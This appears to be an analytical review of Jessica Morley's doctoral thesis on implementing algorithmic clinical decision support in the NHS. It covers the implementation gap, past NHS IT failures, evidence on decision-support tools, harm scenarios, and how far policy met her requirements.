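# Jessica Morley's doctoral research on implementing algorithmic clinical decision support in the NHS

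## Decision support in the NHS and the question the thesis asks

Clinical decision support software gives a clinician information about a particular patient at the moment of a decision, such as a drug-allergy warning or a suggested treatment. The National Health Service (NHS), Britain's tax-funded health service, has used such software for decades, and most of it applies rules that people wrote. In *On Designing an Algorithmically Enhanced NHS* (2023), a doctoral thesis at the University of Oxford, Jessica Morley asks what the NHS would need to make good use of newer software that uses a trained model to work out advice from patient data.

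Morley had already worked on the problem in government. She joined a local NHS commissioning group as an analyst in 2012, and by 2018 she was advising the Department of Health and Social Care on AI. The Bennett Institute's profile *Jess Morley* lists her last policy post as AI subject matter expert at NHSX, a temporary unit for NHS technology policy. In the preface to the thesis, Morley recalls a request to redesign the regulatory framework for AI within six months, when she thought neither she nor her department understood the technology well enough. She later wrote the 2022 Goldacre Review of health data research with Ben Goldacre. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo supervised the thesis, and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, funded it. Morley had helped write NHS technology policy, including a code of conduct for data-driven tools, so the thesis is partly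 a criticism of her own field.

### Passive and algorithmic tools

The British National Formulary, the standard British prescribing reference, is an example of passive decision support. A doctor looks up a drug in it and reads advice that experts have already agreed. Morley's example of algorithmic decision support is a hypothetical hospital alert. The software infers from a patient's record that her circulation has become unstable over the past 15 minutes and that she is about to go into shock. It sends staff a warning they didn't request, with links to her data and to a checklist of next steps.

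Morley's comparison of the two kinds has three parts:

| Part of the software | Passive | Algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Store of knowledge | "If this, then that" rules, usually with one model per outcome | A model trained on data, able to handle many variables and several outcomes |
| Reasoning | Finds the rule that fits the patient's basic details | Infers risks and likely responses from clinical and other data |
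| Display | A basic warning with little explanation | A reasoned recommendation with "explicit causal inference" |

The comparison conflates two distinctions. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020), one of Morley's sources for it, treats the origin of the advice (written rules or machine learning) separately from its delivery (active or passive). Many tools mix these categories. By Morley's account, most NHS hospital trusts use digital sepsis alerts, none of which relied on machine learning at the time. These alerts interrupt the clinician but run on written rules. The origin of the advice matters more for the rest of her argument, because a trained model needs patient data in a way that written rules do not.

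It also matters because Morley hopes these tools will help create a learning healthcare system, which turns data from care into knowledge and feeds it back into care. Clinicians record diagnoses and treatments, researchers train models on those records, and developers build the findings into tools for the clinic. The outcomes of the next round of care then go back into the models. Passive software mostly passes on existing knowledge, so Morley thinks it cannot complete this cycle. A draft NHS strategy for AI set 2030 as the deadline for the UK to have such a system. Morley found little sign of one in 2023, and cites a systematic review of predictive models inside electronic health records that found no British examples.

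### Whether a trained model can give causal advice

A trained model cannot supply "explicit causal inference" by itself. Morley writes that algorithmic tools can handle "complex non-linear associations and so extract causal inferences", but the second does not follow from the first. However flexible the model, it describes which patients tend to have which outcomes under the care they have been getting. A clinician who reads that similar patients responded best to treatment Z will naturally conclude that Z would help this one, but that conclusion could be wrong if doctors had mainly given Z to milder cases. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* (2025) identifies this problem, called confounding, as the obstacle between predicting an outcome and recommending a treatment.

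Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *From algorithms to action*, show how an accurate model can do harm. A model might predict survival in advanced lung cancer from how fast the tumour grows. If it correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, a clinician may withhold palliative radiotherapy, thinking that these patients will not live long enough to benefit. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients die sooner than they would have with treatment. The model still looks accurate because it predicted poor survival. Larger datasets and more flexible algorithms do not solve this problem.

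An ordinary prognostic model estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome Y for patients with characteristics X. To choose a treatment, a clinician needs E[Y(a) | X], the expected outcome for those patients if the clinician chose treatment a. British clinicians use QRISK, a score that estimates ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, to help them decide about statins. But as Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, QRISK has no method for estimating a patient's risk with and without the drug.

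One common way to add causal reasoning to a prediction model is to fix the effect of a treatment at a causal estimate, for instance from trials. Sperrin and colleagues point out that this goes wrong at the patient's next visit. If blood pressure tablets have brought a reading down from 140 to 130, the model counts the benefit twice, once for the tablets and again for the lower reading. They propose keeping the untreated value of 140 in the calculation, and they tried this and several extensions on the records of 4 million people. Causal advice is therefore possible, but people have to supply the effect estimates and an assumed diagram of what causes what.

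Plain prediction is still useful. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to the view that non-causal models are futile or harmful, because estimating a patient's risk is a legitimate aim in its own right. In Morley's shock alert, a good prediction is enough to show a nurse which patient to look at first, but the recommended next steps need evidence about their effects.

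Morley limits the thesis to tools that work mainly on structured clinical data and that clinicians use at the point of care in England, which excludes software that reads medical images. This was a change of plan, or at least of emphasis, from 2020, when Wellcome's grant summary, *Designing an Algorithmically Enhanced National Health Service*, used scan-reading software as its example and promised four case studies. Morley acknowledges that the evidence for imaging tools is considerably stronger. In August 2023 NICE, which issues national clinical guidance, approved nine of them for planning radiotherapy, which could save 3 to 80 minutes per plan. Her pessimism about implementation therefore does not extend to imaging, the area of medical AI that had advanced furthest.

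### Three failed programmes

Morley expects trouble because of the NHS's record with large technology projects. Tony Blair's government launched the National Programme for IT in 2002, mainly to create an electronic record for every patient. Morley compares an initial budget of £6.2 billion with a 2011 estimate of more than £11.4 billion, which she describes as the cost of completing the promised upgrades, but the two figures measure different things. According to a minister's written answer in Hansard (2004), the first projection was £2.3 billion for the two years to March 2006, and £6.2 billion was the figure after the award of eight contracts. Digital Health's *NAO gives positive account of NHS CfH* (2006) reported that the auditors' first forecast for the whole programme was £12.4 billion. The £11.4 billion in the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011)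 is also a total for the whole programme. It includes local NHS costs, and £6.4 billion of it had already been spent by March 2011.

The total forecast, then, did not nearly double, but the amount the money would buy fell sharply. The National Audit Office found that the department had cut the number of acute hospital trusts due to receive record systems from 171 to 122. In London, the department had dropped all 1,243 GP practices and about half the acute hospital systems, but had saved only £73 million on a contract of £1,021 million. The auditors concluded that the £2.7 billion spent on care records systems was not value for money, and the government dismantled the programme that September. The National Audit Office's later *Review of the final benefits statement* was slightly more favourable. It reported that the department forecast lifetime benefits of £10.7 billion against costs of £9.8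 billion, though the auditors thought it very uncertain that the benefits would materialise.

Care.data, which began in 2013, failed for another reason. The Health and Social Care Information Centre planned to extract records from every GP practice and hospital, link them, remove names and addresses, and make them available to researchers and planners. A 2012 Act gave it legal authority to do this. It sent a leaflet about the scheme to every household in England, but many people said they never saw it, and it did not set out who would have access to the data. Privacy campaigners pointed out that someone could still re-identify patients. The scheme closed in July 2016. A successor with similar aims went on indefinite hold in 2021, after the number of people opting out more than doubled.

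The third case is Streams, an app that Google's subsidiary DeepMind built with the Royal Free hospital in London to help clinicians spot acute kidney injury. The hospital gave DeepMind about 1.6 million patient records, believing that it did not need consent because the app was for direct care. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, ruled in *Royal Free* (2017) that the hospital had broken the Data Protection Act and had not adequately informed patients.

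None of the three was algorithmic decision support in Morley's sense. The first was a records programme, the second was a data-collection scheme, and she classes Streams as presentational software of the older type. They provide evidence about the foundations algorithmic tools would need, but any forecast about the tools themselves relies on analogy.

### From command to design

Morley concludes from this history that complex systems have to be designed, because nobody can make them work through "command and control", in which a small central group diagnoses the problem, chooses the solution and sets out a linear series of steps. She accepts that this approach can work for upgrading an existing technology. She argues that it fails when the aim is to create a new system inside an old one, where many people and organisations react to each other in ways planners cannot foresee. A designer in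 her sense studies how the present system behaves, sets a direction and some limits, and lets local organisations decide the rest.

The National Programme fits this account well. Margaret Hodge, who chaired the Commons committee that examined it, said in the UK Parliament's *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011) that a one-size-fits-all system had "proven to be unworkable". But the programme also delivered a national broadband network and a system for sharing X-rays, and the National Audit Office thought most of these national systems valuable. Central direction seems to have worked for shared infrastructure but failed for records that had to suit each hospital's way of working. Streams fits less well, because it was one hospital's agreement with one company, and the problem was the handling of patients' data.

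Morley uses the logic of design, a method developed by her supervisor, Floridi. The designer starts from a purpose and asks what a system must have to serve it. Each of these requirements is necessary for success, but meeting all of them does not guarantee it. Morley first establishes why something new is needed, then identifies the requirements and checks whether policy covers them, and finally arranges them in a model. She leaves out verification and validation, the stages that would test the design.

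The research question that Morley sets herself is which requirements the NHS's information infrastructure must meet before the "successful implementation" of algorithmic decision support is possible. Implementation covers development, deployment and use. "Information infrastructure" has eight components, which she takes from the health informatics researchers Dean Sittig and Hardeep Singh:

- hardware and software, such as record systems
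- clinical content, meaning the data in them
- the interface between clinician and computer
- people, including patients and developers
- workflow and communication
- an organisation's internal policies and culture
- external rules and pressures, such as data protection law
- measurement and monitoring

In the thesis, "successful" means technically feasible, socially acceptable, ethically justifiable and legally compliant. Morley derived these four criteria by grouping 31 success factors from earlier research: 3 technical, 16 sociocultural, 5 ethical and 7 regulatory. Benefit to patients is not a separate criterion. Evidence of efficacy and safety is in the regulatory group, which is odd because many clinicians would ask about it first.

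### How Morley gathered the evidence

The thesis draws on three bodies of material. The largest is a realist review, a type of literature review for complicated policies whose results depend on where and how people carry them out. A realist reviewer asks what makes a programme work, for whom and in what circumstances, whereas an ordinary review of a treatment tests whether it works on average. The reviewer also reads studies partly for the assumptions behind them. This method suited Morley because she wanted explanations of success and failure that she could turn into requirements.

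Morley's searches returned 3,584 results. Removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts left 1,117, of which she could not obtain 556. She read the other 561 in full and kept 135. New-literature alerts and reference lists added another 78, for a total of 213. Losing about half of the articles that had passed screening is a serious gap, since there is no evidence that they resembled the ones she read. She also worked alone, so she calls her search "systematised" and does not claim a full systematic review.

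Little of this literature was about the NHS, so Morley used interviews to check it against British conditions and to find out why people held the views they did. She recruited 85 people through social media and NHS online forums and interviewed 73 of them over six weeks from October 2022. The interviewees included eight clinicians, eight technologists, and seven each of patients, policymakers, NHS analysts and clinical academics. People who volunteer for such interviews probably care more about health data than their colleagues do. To protect their anonymity, Morley cites interviewees by number and never quotes them, so readers can see that someone raised a point but not how they put it.

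The third source is government policy. Morley read 113 documents in full and analysed 62: 35 policy papers, 24 guidance documents and 3 consultations. She used them to see which requirements policy already covered. She also read them as rhetoric, because she holds that the way officials describe a problem shapes the solutions they consider. She searched in June 2023 for documents dating back to May 2015, so her findings about policy describe the Conservative governments of those years.

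## Why algorithmic tools stall between development and routine care

Many medical prediction models do well in published papers but never reach a clinic. Morley calls this the implementation gap, a term she takes from Seneviratne and colleagues (2020). In their account, researchers usually train a healthcare algorithm on historical records and publish a good receiver operating characteristic curve, a graph of how well the algorithm separates patients who have a condition from those who don't. The algorithm then goes unused and ends up in the "model graveyard".

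Morley's evidence for the gap is mostly a lack of tools in use. The review that found no British models inside electronic health records (EHRs) did find some elsewhere, but only 10% of them used machine learning. DEPLOYR, a system for putting researchers' models directly into a hospital's EHR, came from Stanford's academic hospital, which is not a typical setting.

The most direct NHS evidence concerns sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In *Prevalence of electronic screening for sepsis in National Health Service acute hospitals*, Honeyford, Nwosu and colleagues (2023) gathered information on 99 hospital trusts, mostly through freedom of information requests. Of these, 84 had an electronic health record (EHR) and 59 had a digital sepsis alert. Most of the alerts used NEWS2, a score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs, which a nurse can work out on paper.

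Honeyford and colleagues reported finding "no evidence" of data-driven algorithms, a slightly weaker claim than Morley's that there were none. Five trusts gave too little detail to identify the algorithm, and another four would not disclose it. One trust said it did not know the exact algorithm its own alert used. The overall picture is probably right, but it covers only one condition, and a few hospitals could be exceptions.

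### The NASSS framework

Morley explains the gap using the NASSS framework (non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability), which Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues published in 2017. Its central claim is that health technologies are more likely to fail in more complex settings, meaning those with more uncertainty and more parts that depend on one another. An assessor works through questions in seven domains: the condition, the technology, the value proposition, the adopters, the organisations, the external context, and adaptation over time.

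Researchers have mostly used NASSS to explain failures afterwards, though its creators recommend using it early in planning. Morley sorts the findings of her literature review and interviews into the framework's domains and finds passive tools simpler than algorithmic ones in all seven.

The first domain is the condition. A simple condition has a clear definition, affects people in much the same way and needs only one service to manage it. Guidelines largely avoid complexity by assuming an average patient with no other illnesses. Algorithmic tools are supposed to handle thousands of interacting variables, and their advice may change as medical knowledge does. The tools differ from guidelines more in what they attempt than in the conditions they address. A patient with diabetes and failing kidneys is just as complicated when a doctor looks up a drug in the British National Formulary, but the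 doctor then has to adapt the advice.

The contrast between passive and algorithmic tools is clearer in the second domain, technology. Known professional bodies write the passive tools, which usually run as separate applications and need no live patient data. One pharmacist told Morley that they could name every company producing these tools. For algorithmic tools, interviewees said that nobody kept a list of the pop-ups in use and that the medical devices regulator had no register of them.

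Algorithmic tools also depend on records that NHS staff keep to run the service, and those records vary in accuracy and detail. What a GP enters can depend on which codes appear in a drop-down menu, the order they appear in, and whether the practice gets paid for recording the condition. A model trained on these records could learn patterns that reflect payment rules rather than disease.

The tool then has to read those records in real time. Two companies supply most GP systems, but a hospital's intensive care unit may use a different EHR from its emergency department. In the most extreme cases Morley heard about, one record system served a single type of scan and opened on only one computer. In the sepsis survey, which supports Morley's account, Honeyford and colleagues counted more than 20 suppliers and found that over a fifth of trusts with an EHR used a mix. Staff need extra logins and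 have to type in data the tool cannot reach. One interviewee warned that people forced to use badly connected systems invent unsafe workarounds.

Interviewees also complained of too many pop-ups, which can lead to alert fatigue, where clinicians see so many warnings that they miss important ones. Morley presents these complaints as experience of algorithmic tools, but by her own account the NHS had hardly any. The alerts hospitals described in the sepsis survey were based on simple scores. Many of the complaints are probably about older software, though a trained model's warnings would appear on the same screens, where clinicians could miss them too.

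### Do the tools help patients?

The third domain, the value proposition, is the balance of costs and benefits. Morley's main concern here is the quality of the evidence. She cites a systematic review by Aleman and colleagues (2021) in which 2.2% of the included studies evaluated patient outcomes. Studies more often report the area under the curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a patient with the condition above one without it. A model can score highly on this measure and still help nobody, for example if doctors had already spotted the patients it flags. Replication studies are even rarer, at about three per thousand in the literature Coiera and Tong (2021) examined.

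Morley also objects that researchers have no agreed trial design. Of 19 recent trials, she counts 4 with a single arm, 13 that were cluster randomised and only 2 that were large multi-centre randomised trials, which she calls the traditional gold standard. This undervalues the cluster trials, which are also randomised but assign whole clinics or groups of doctors. That design is often better for decision support, because a doctor who learns something from an alert about one patient may treat the next patient differently too, which would blur a comparison between individuals.

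Morley argues that hospitals will find investment in algorithmic tools hard to justify, citing the size of the benefit in a meta-analysis of more than 100 trials. In *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) pooled data from 1.2 million patients and found that decision support raised the share receiving the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received that care, so the typical gain would raise the share to about 45%. Morley cites the figure as a result for "[A]CDSS", her abbreviation for algorithmic tools with the "A" in brackets.

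The brackets obscure what Kwan and colleagues studied, which was on-screen tools inside the EHR that prompt doctors to follow a recommended step, from drug-allergy alerts to tools that use clinical prediction rules. The 5.8 points come mostly from rule-based alerts like the sepsis ones. They are little evidence about trained models, since Kwan and colleagues describe machine learning as "eagerly awaited". They also don't cover Morley's passive tools, because the meta-analysis excluded applications separate from the EHR.

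These tools had much less effect on patients' health than on what doctors did. In the 30 trials with yes-or-no clinical results, such as reaching a blood pressure target, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. Effects on recommended care varied widely, with gains of at least 10 points in a quarter of the trials and 62 points in one. Tools did better if they made doctors give a reason for ignoring the advice or let them act on it from the same screen, but no combination of features explained the variation.

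Kwan and colleagues conclude that the modest effects of alerts limit what AI can achieve, because even a good algorithm's output still reaches the patient through an alert that a busy doctor may dismiss. This is more worrying for Morley's hopes than a shortage of trials. Kwan and colleagues still think some small gains are worthwhile, since a few more vaccinations per hundred patients can matter across a population.

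British evidence on rule-based sepsis tools is mixed as well. Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025), in *Digital innovation in healthcare*, compared deaths before and after three trusts introduced screening tools, one on paper and two digital. Deaths fell in all three, but after the researchers adjusted for existing trends and patient mix, only one of the digital tools still showed a significant fall, with the odds of death 17% lower. In her summary table, Morley credits passive tools with a "clear evidence base", which may be fair for guidelines that resemble printed ones. But the record of older software that interrupts people looks closer to the uncertain one she gives algorithmic tools.

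### The 2021 proposal for evaluation

Two years before the thesis, Morley named the lack of agreed standards for testing health AI as a main cause of the stall. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) starts from clinicians' duty to do no harm, which normally means using treatments that have passed a randomised trial. AI fits this routine badly because a model may change after the trial, its effect depends on how people respond to it, and some clinical problems have no agreed right answer to test it against.

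The authors searched for work published between 1970 and 2020 and kept 41 papers out of 6,228 results. The need for testing was hardly news. In 1975 Shortliffe and Davis had already set out eight steps for introducing decision support, including a formal test of performance and a trial in a realistic setting. What had been missing, according to Morley and colleagues, was a synthesis that regulators and developers could use. They arranged the material into four phases:

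1. **Preclinical:** developers show that the tool is a suitable answer to the clinical problem. They define the outcomes it should achieve, preferably in public, so that they cannot switch to more convenient ones later.
2. **Exploratory:** they test its accuracy on held-back data, then on patients from another place or time, and then on new patients at several centres.
3. **Definitive:** ideally, a prospective randomised trial follows.
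4. **Monitoring:** somebody keeps checking safety after release.

In the second phase, the standard a tool must meet depends on its use. A triage tool must be good at telling urgent from non-urgent cases, while a tool that gives patients a risk figure to discuss with their doctor must be accurate for every kind of patient. The authors therefore want clinicians to agree beforehand on what counts as correct.

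This is a sensible checklist, and it would have exposed most of the weaknesses in the studies that Morley later criticised. It is based largely on other reviews, which made up 29 of the 41 papers. By 2023 she had broadened her explanation of why the tools stall, and evaluation became one difficulty among many.

### Staff, organisations and the law

The fourth domain, adopters, concerns what can happen when staff doubt a tool. One interviewee's hospital had software to identify patients who needed blood-thinning medication, but staff used it only because a contract required them to. The nurses thought the software left out relevant factors, so they often did the calculation by hand first and then entered the answer into the software. This added to their work, although the tool was meant to reduce it.

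Morley links this distrust to a lack of training in data science and to models whose reasoning doctors cannot explain to patients. Some clinicians also suspected that policymakers wanted the tools for monitoring staff. Other interviewees, particularly pharmacists, were enthusiastic. For passive tools, Morley treats adoption as settled because they are already in use, which is too generous. Kouri and colleagues (2022), quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, found in a meta-analysis that average uptake of computerised decision support was 34.2%. Only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies had reported uptake.

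The fifth domain is organisations. Morley counts more than 6,500 GP practices, 219 trusts and 1,129 hospitals in England, with different systems and ways of working. A developer who sells to one trust has to start again at the next, and a reorganisation may remove the customer. The tool must be general enough to sell widely but still fit each hospital's treatment pathways. Developers told Morley they could not find the "front door". Frequent restructuring also encourages organisations to guard their data as a competitive advantage, which makes it harder to assemble enough records to train a model.

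Liability was people's biggest worry in the sixth domain, the external context. Responsibility is fairly clear when a doctor follows bad advice from a textbook, but with an algorithmic tool it could lie with the developer, the supplier of the data, the hospital that bought the tool, the firm that installed it or the doctor. A doctor who overrides good advice may also be liable. Morley found no case law settling these questions, although legal scholars had discussed them since at least 1985. Some interviewees feared ending up in a coroner's court.

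Data rules are another obstacle, because the permissions an NHS organisation needs depend on whether it is using records for direct care, research or service evaluation. A tool that learns from the patients it helps to treat arguably uses them for all three, and in the Streams case a hospital had badly misjudged the boundary between these uses. Trusts also lacked clear guidance on what to charge companies for data that might produce a valuable product.

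The last domain, adaptation over time, contains two problems that Morley tends to run together. Some models keep learning after release, so the software in use may no longer be the version a regulator approved. A developer can avoid this by freezing the model, but a frozen model gets less accurate as patients, treatments and recording habits change. For example, Honeyford and colleagues point out that digital sepsis tools often automate the coding of sepsis, which can increase the number of recorded cases. A model trained on the older records would then be applied to a different pattern of diagnoses, even if the patients were the same. Someone therefore has to keep checking the model after it is installed.

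### Were attempts really failing?

Morley concludes that attempts to introduce algorithmic tools across the NHS are "failing", but her evidence supports a weaker claim, and "stalled" seems a fair description. "Failing" implies a series of attempts that she does not document. The chapter has very few examples of a particular tool that a hospital tried, with an account of what went wrong, and in the blood-thinner case the hospital was still using the software. The sepsis survey shows an absence of machine learning, which would also be true if most hospitals had never tried it. Most of the trials she discusses took place abroad.

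NASSS cannot fill this gap because it is built on the assumption that complexity leads to failure. Finding complexity in all seven domains shows where problems might arise, but identifying which kinds of complexity matter would require comparing tools that succeeded with tools that didn't. The comparison with passive tools is a poor substitute because those tools have had about forty years to become established, and Morley notes that they too faced scepticism in the early 1990s. Some of the problems she identifies with algorithmic tools may arise because the tools are new.

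Better evidence came after the thesis, though from imaging, which Morley had excluded. In 2023 NHS England gave £21 million to groups of hospitals to introduce AI for chest X-rays and CT scans in 66 of England's 124 acute trusts. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues studied the programme in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025), using 51 interviews, observations of 57 meetings and other activities, and 166 documents. The plan was to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the tools in December. The three groups the researchers studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024. The tools were in use in 24 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025.

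The causes of delay closely match several of Morley's domains. Technicians often had to connect the same tool separately in each trust because the imaging systems differed. Many trusts would not or could not process safety and data-protection forms that did not follow their own templates. Some of the people choosing between suppliers doubted they knew enough about AI to do it. Senior clinicians asked who would be accountable for a missed diagnosis, and the training did not cover this. It helped to have dedicated project managers and clinicians who championed the tools.

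This is good support for her account of the obstacles, though Ramsay and colleagues also used NASSS, so they examined the same areas. It gives less support to her pessimism, because about two-thirds of the trusts had a working tool eighteen months after the planned start, even if progress was slow. It is hard to judge how far these findings apply to her own subject. These hospitals had national money and support, and staff looked at the AI's reading only after making their own. A tool that reads one scan also needs much less from the rest of the record than a tool that infers treatment advice from a patient's history, so I expect the tools Morley has in mind to be harder to install.

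The delays also meant that the researchers could not study the tools in everyday use. The full report on this phase, *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), reviewed 114 articles from around the world on AI in radiology and still found gaps in the evidence on cost-effectiveness and patients' experiences.

The randomised trial LungIMPACT has since tested one benefit directly. According to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, researchers in five NHS trusts used AI to move abnormal X-rays up the queue for a radiologist, and analysed 93,326 X-rays. The median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. Among the 558 patients diagnosed with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with AI prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that was not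 significant.

The wait came from the later steps, such as booking a CT scan and finding a clinic slot. Under NHS guidance, patients should have a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but even those on the fast track waited a median of six days with AI and seven without. Morley had warned in the thesis that more accurate diagnosis would not by itself get patients through the system faster, because that depends on demand, staffing and how the NHS allocates its resources.

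## The conditions for success and how far NHS policy meets them

A tool that staff use every day could still make care worse, so Morley works out what harm algorithmic decision support might do before deciding what the NHS needs. This is difficult because of the Collingridge dilemma. People can still control a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is entrenched, and slow and expensive to change.

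Morley rejects waiting until the risks are clearer, because nobody has agreed how much risk should trigger a pause, some effects of a complex system appear only once people use it, and doctors routinely accept some risk for a likely benefit. She prefers to imagine how things could go wrong, so that designers can guard against it from the start. She built three scenarios from the NHS Constitution (which sets out the service's principles), her interviews and the literature on medical ethics. They are not forecasts, and she doesn't estimate how likely they are.

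### The three scenarios

In scenario A, "the patient is displaced from the centre of care". Software that works from the record can use only what staff have entered. Much of this is in SNOMED codes, the NHS's standard terms for symptoms, diagnoses and treatments. If clinicians come to treat a code as proof that a patient has a condition, and a missing code as proof that the patient doesn't, they will give less weight to what patients say about how they feel.

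Risk prediction could also change what people expect of patients. The sociologist Talcott Parsons argued that society excuses sick people from their usual duties as long as they seek help and follow advice. Morley fears that healthy people with a risk score would become permanently "not ill yet", with a constant duty to look after themselves. Staff tend to give less reassurance and sympathy to patients they see as uncooperative, and someone who can't afford to follow the software's advice may look uncooperative. Doctors who offer genetic screening already recognise a right not to know about future illness, and constant scoring in the background would make that right hard to exercise.

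Morley's worry about codes assumes that clinicians will use the software for "all decisions" about diagnosis, but a nurse who gets an alert about shock can still ask the patient how she feels. The worry about permanent risk scores depends partly on data from wearable devices, although Morley had limited the thesis to tools that work mainly on clinical records. That worry has become more relevant since the thesis. Morley's later slides, *AI and the NHS*, quote a passage from the 10 Year Health Plan in which the government foresees sensors in homes and "even the workplace", and wearables with built-in AI that predict illness and coach the wearer.

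In Scenario B, "the fundamentals of care are disrupted", above all the trust between patient and clinician. A doctor judges whether advice is plausible, fits the rest of the case and suits what the patient wants, whereas a model's advice may be based only on statistical accuracy. If managers treat the model's answer as the standard, doctors may stop questioning it and gradually lose the skill to do so. Patients could also get a diagnosis long before anyone can treat them, because a model that predicts disease doesn't take into account whether staff and equipment are available. And if nobody knows who is responsible for a mistake, people may lose trust in the health service as a whole.

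Several interviewees feared this loss of skill, but Morley has no measurements of it. Evidence on older software suggests the opposite problem is more common, since clinicians ignore much of the advice they get. They might follow advice from a more accurate tool more often, and the danger Morley describes would then grow as the tools improved.

In scenario C, "the NHS ceases to be 'for all'". Women and ethnic minorities are under-represented in many medical datasets, so a model may be less accurate for them. Records also contain more about diagnoses and drugs than about income or living conditions. Morley gives the example of an ethnic group that lives in a polluted area and has a high rate of lung cancer. If the data doesn't include pollution, the model may treat ethnicity as the predictor. Members of the group might then get useless advice on prevention and be blamed if they fell ill.

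She adds a digital version of the inverse care law, the GP Julian Tudor Hart's 1971 observation that good medical care tends to be least available where people need it most. People with money and confidence use health services and tracking devices more, which produces more data about them. Models then predict their risks more accurately, so they receive still more preventive care. This scenario has the firmest basis of the three, because the gaps in NHS records already exist and developers can check for unequal accuracy by testing a model separately on each group.

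### From a flaw to a requirement

Morley turns these harms into requirements using a checklist for health information systems by Richard Heeks and colleagues. The checklist divides a system into seven domains, and she drops the last, "other resources". In each of the other six, she links a flaw in the NHS's current infrastructure to a harm from the scenarios. She then sets what she calls a vision requirement, a general statement of what the NHS would need to avoid that harm, and lists more specific delivery requirements for achieving it.

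In the information domain, the flaws are messy, incomplete records and software that clinicians find hard to interpret. A model trained on such records could measure some patients against norms they cannot meet, as in scenario A. A doctor who cannot interpret the model's advice cannot discuss it openly with the patient, which damages the trust at stake in scenario B. The vision requirement is "epistemic certainty", meaning clinicians are confident the advice is valid and will help them and their patients make better decisions together. "Certainty" is a poor name for this, because a risk score is inherently uncertain. Clinicians need good reason to trust the advice and some idea of how often it is wrong.

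Three delivery requirements follow: consistently good data quality, enough data, and outputs that clinicians can interpret. Morley then searched her 62 policy documents for commitments that matched them:

- **Quantity** had the best coverage. Several strategies promised population-scale datasets, and the plan for genomics included sequencing people from more ethnic groups. None considered whether a dataset had enough patients with a particular condition.
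- **Quality** had little. A cross-government framework told projects to "commit to data quality" without making clear what that meant, and there was hardly anything on cleaning and documenting existing records.
- **Interpretability** had almost nothing. Two documents mentioned explainable AI in general terms. None mentioned the "five rights" of decision support, a checklist covering what information the software gives, to whom, in what format, through which channel and when.

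Morley gave the domain a sociotechnical gap score of 6. On her scale, 0 means no difference between the ideal and the policy, 5 means some difference, and 10 means "complete and radical difference". She repeated the exercise for the other domains:

| Domain | Vision requirement | Main delivery requirements | Gap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Epistemic certainty | Good data quality, sufficient quantity, interpretable outputs | 6 |
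| Technology | Robust information exchange | User-friendly records, privacy-preserving data access, integration of tools, protection from supplier lock-in | 6 |
| Process | Validated outcomes | Clear clinical outcomes, careful model development, technical and clinical testing, local calibration, ongoing evaluation | 8 |
| Objectives and values | Actively protected values | Commitment to collective provision, patient-centred care and quality | 9 |
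| Staff and knowledge | Autonomous staff | Data-literate leaders, skilled and valued analysts, clinicians confident enough to overrule the software | 3 |
| Management systems and structures | Meaningful accountability | Workable data rules, regulated devices, protection for clinicians and patients, auditability | 7 |
| **Mean** | | | **6.5** |

### Infrastructure and the Goldacre Review

The technology requirements cover both the data that developers use to train their tools and the systems that clinicians use. Policy in 2023 focused on getting an electronic record into every hospital, with a target of 90% of trusts by the end of that year, and gave little attention to whether the records were easy to use. It would also have let a company that supplies a hospital's record system block a rival's decision tool, even if the tool had proved safe and effective.

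Data access was the strongest part of this domain, and Morley draws on the Goldacre Review here. The NHS has often given researchers access by removing names from records and sending out copies, which puts privacy at risk and makes it hard to track who holds them. Goldacre and Morley wanted researchers to work instead in trusted research environments, which are secure platforms where they can analyse detailed records without taking them away. They also wanted the NHS to treat cleaning and documenting data as serious work, and to pay its analysts properly.

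Shared platforms could provide developers of algorithmic tools with large, representative datasets. Without a central arrangement, a developer might have to negotiate with more than 9,000 organisations that each control part of the data. By 2022 the government had said that these platforms, which the NHS calls secure data environments, would become the default for research. But it had not settled their technical specifications, and some researchers doubted that the platforms could support the training of complex models.

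### Evidence and regulation

The process requirements cover a tool from the first idea to daily use, much like the four phases in Morley's 2021 proposal for evaluation. Developers and clinicians should agree on a measurable result for patients before anyone builds a model. After testing, each hospital should check the tool on its own patients, adjust it if necessary, and keep checking it. NICE already expected developers to show evidence for the benefits they claimed, but it did not require local evidence and implicitly assumed that a model's performance would stay the same over time. Morley also found no requirement to publish test results. She scored this domain 8.

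Regulation, which falls under management systems, scored 7. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, intended to cover all software that turns input data into output data, including algorithmic decision support. But it planned no AI-specific requirements and did not intend to regulate evidence that a tool works. Policy also barely covered who should compensate a patient after bad advice. Auditability did much better, with detailed guidance on recording where public bodies use AI and how they have assessed it.

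### Why workforce scored best and values worst

Policy covered the staff requirements well. Ministers had promised data training for boards, better careers for analysts, and digital skills in university courses for clinicians. Morley thinks the remaining gap is narrow because governments know how to revise a curriculum or fund a scholarship. Policy had not directly addressed clinicians' right to overrule the software, but she expects training to give clinicians some of the confidence they need to do so.

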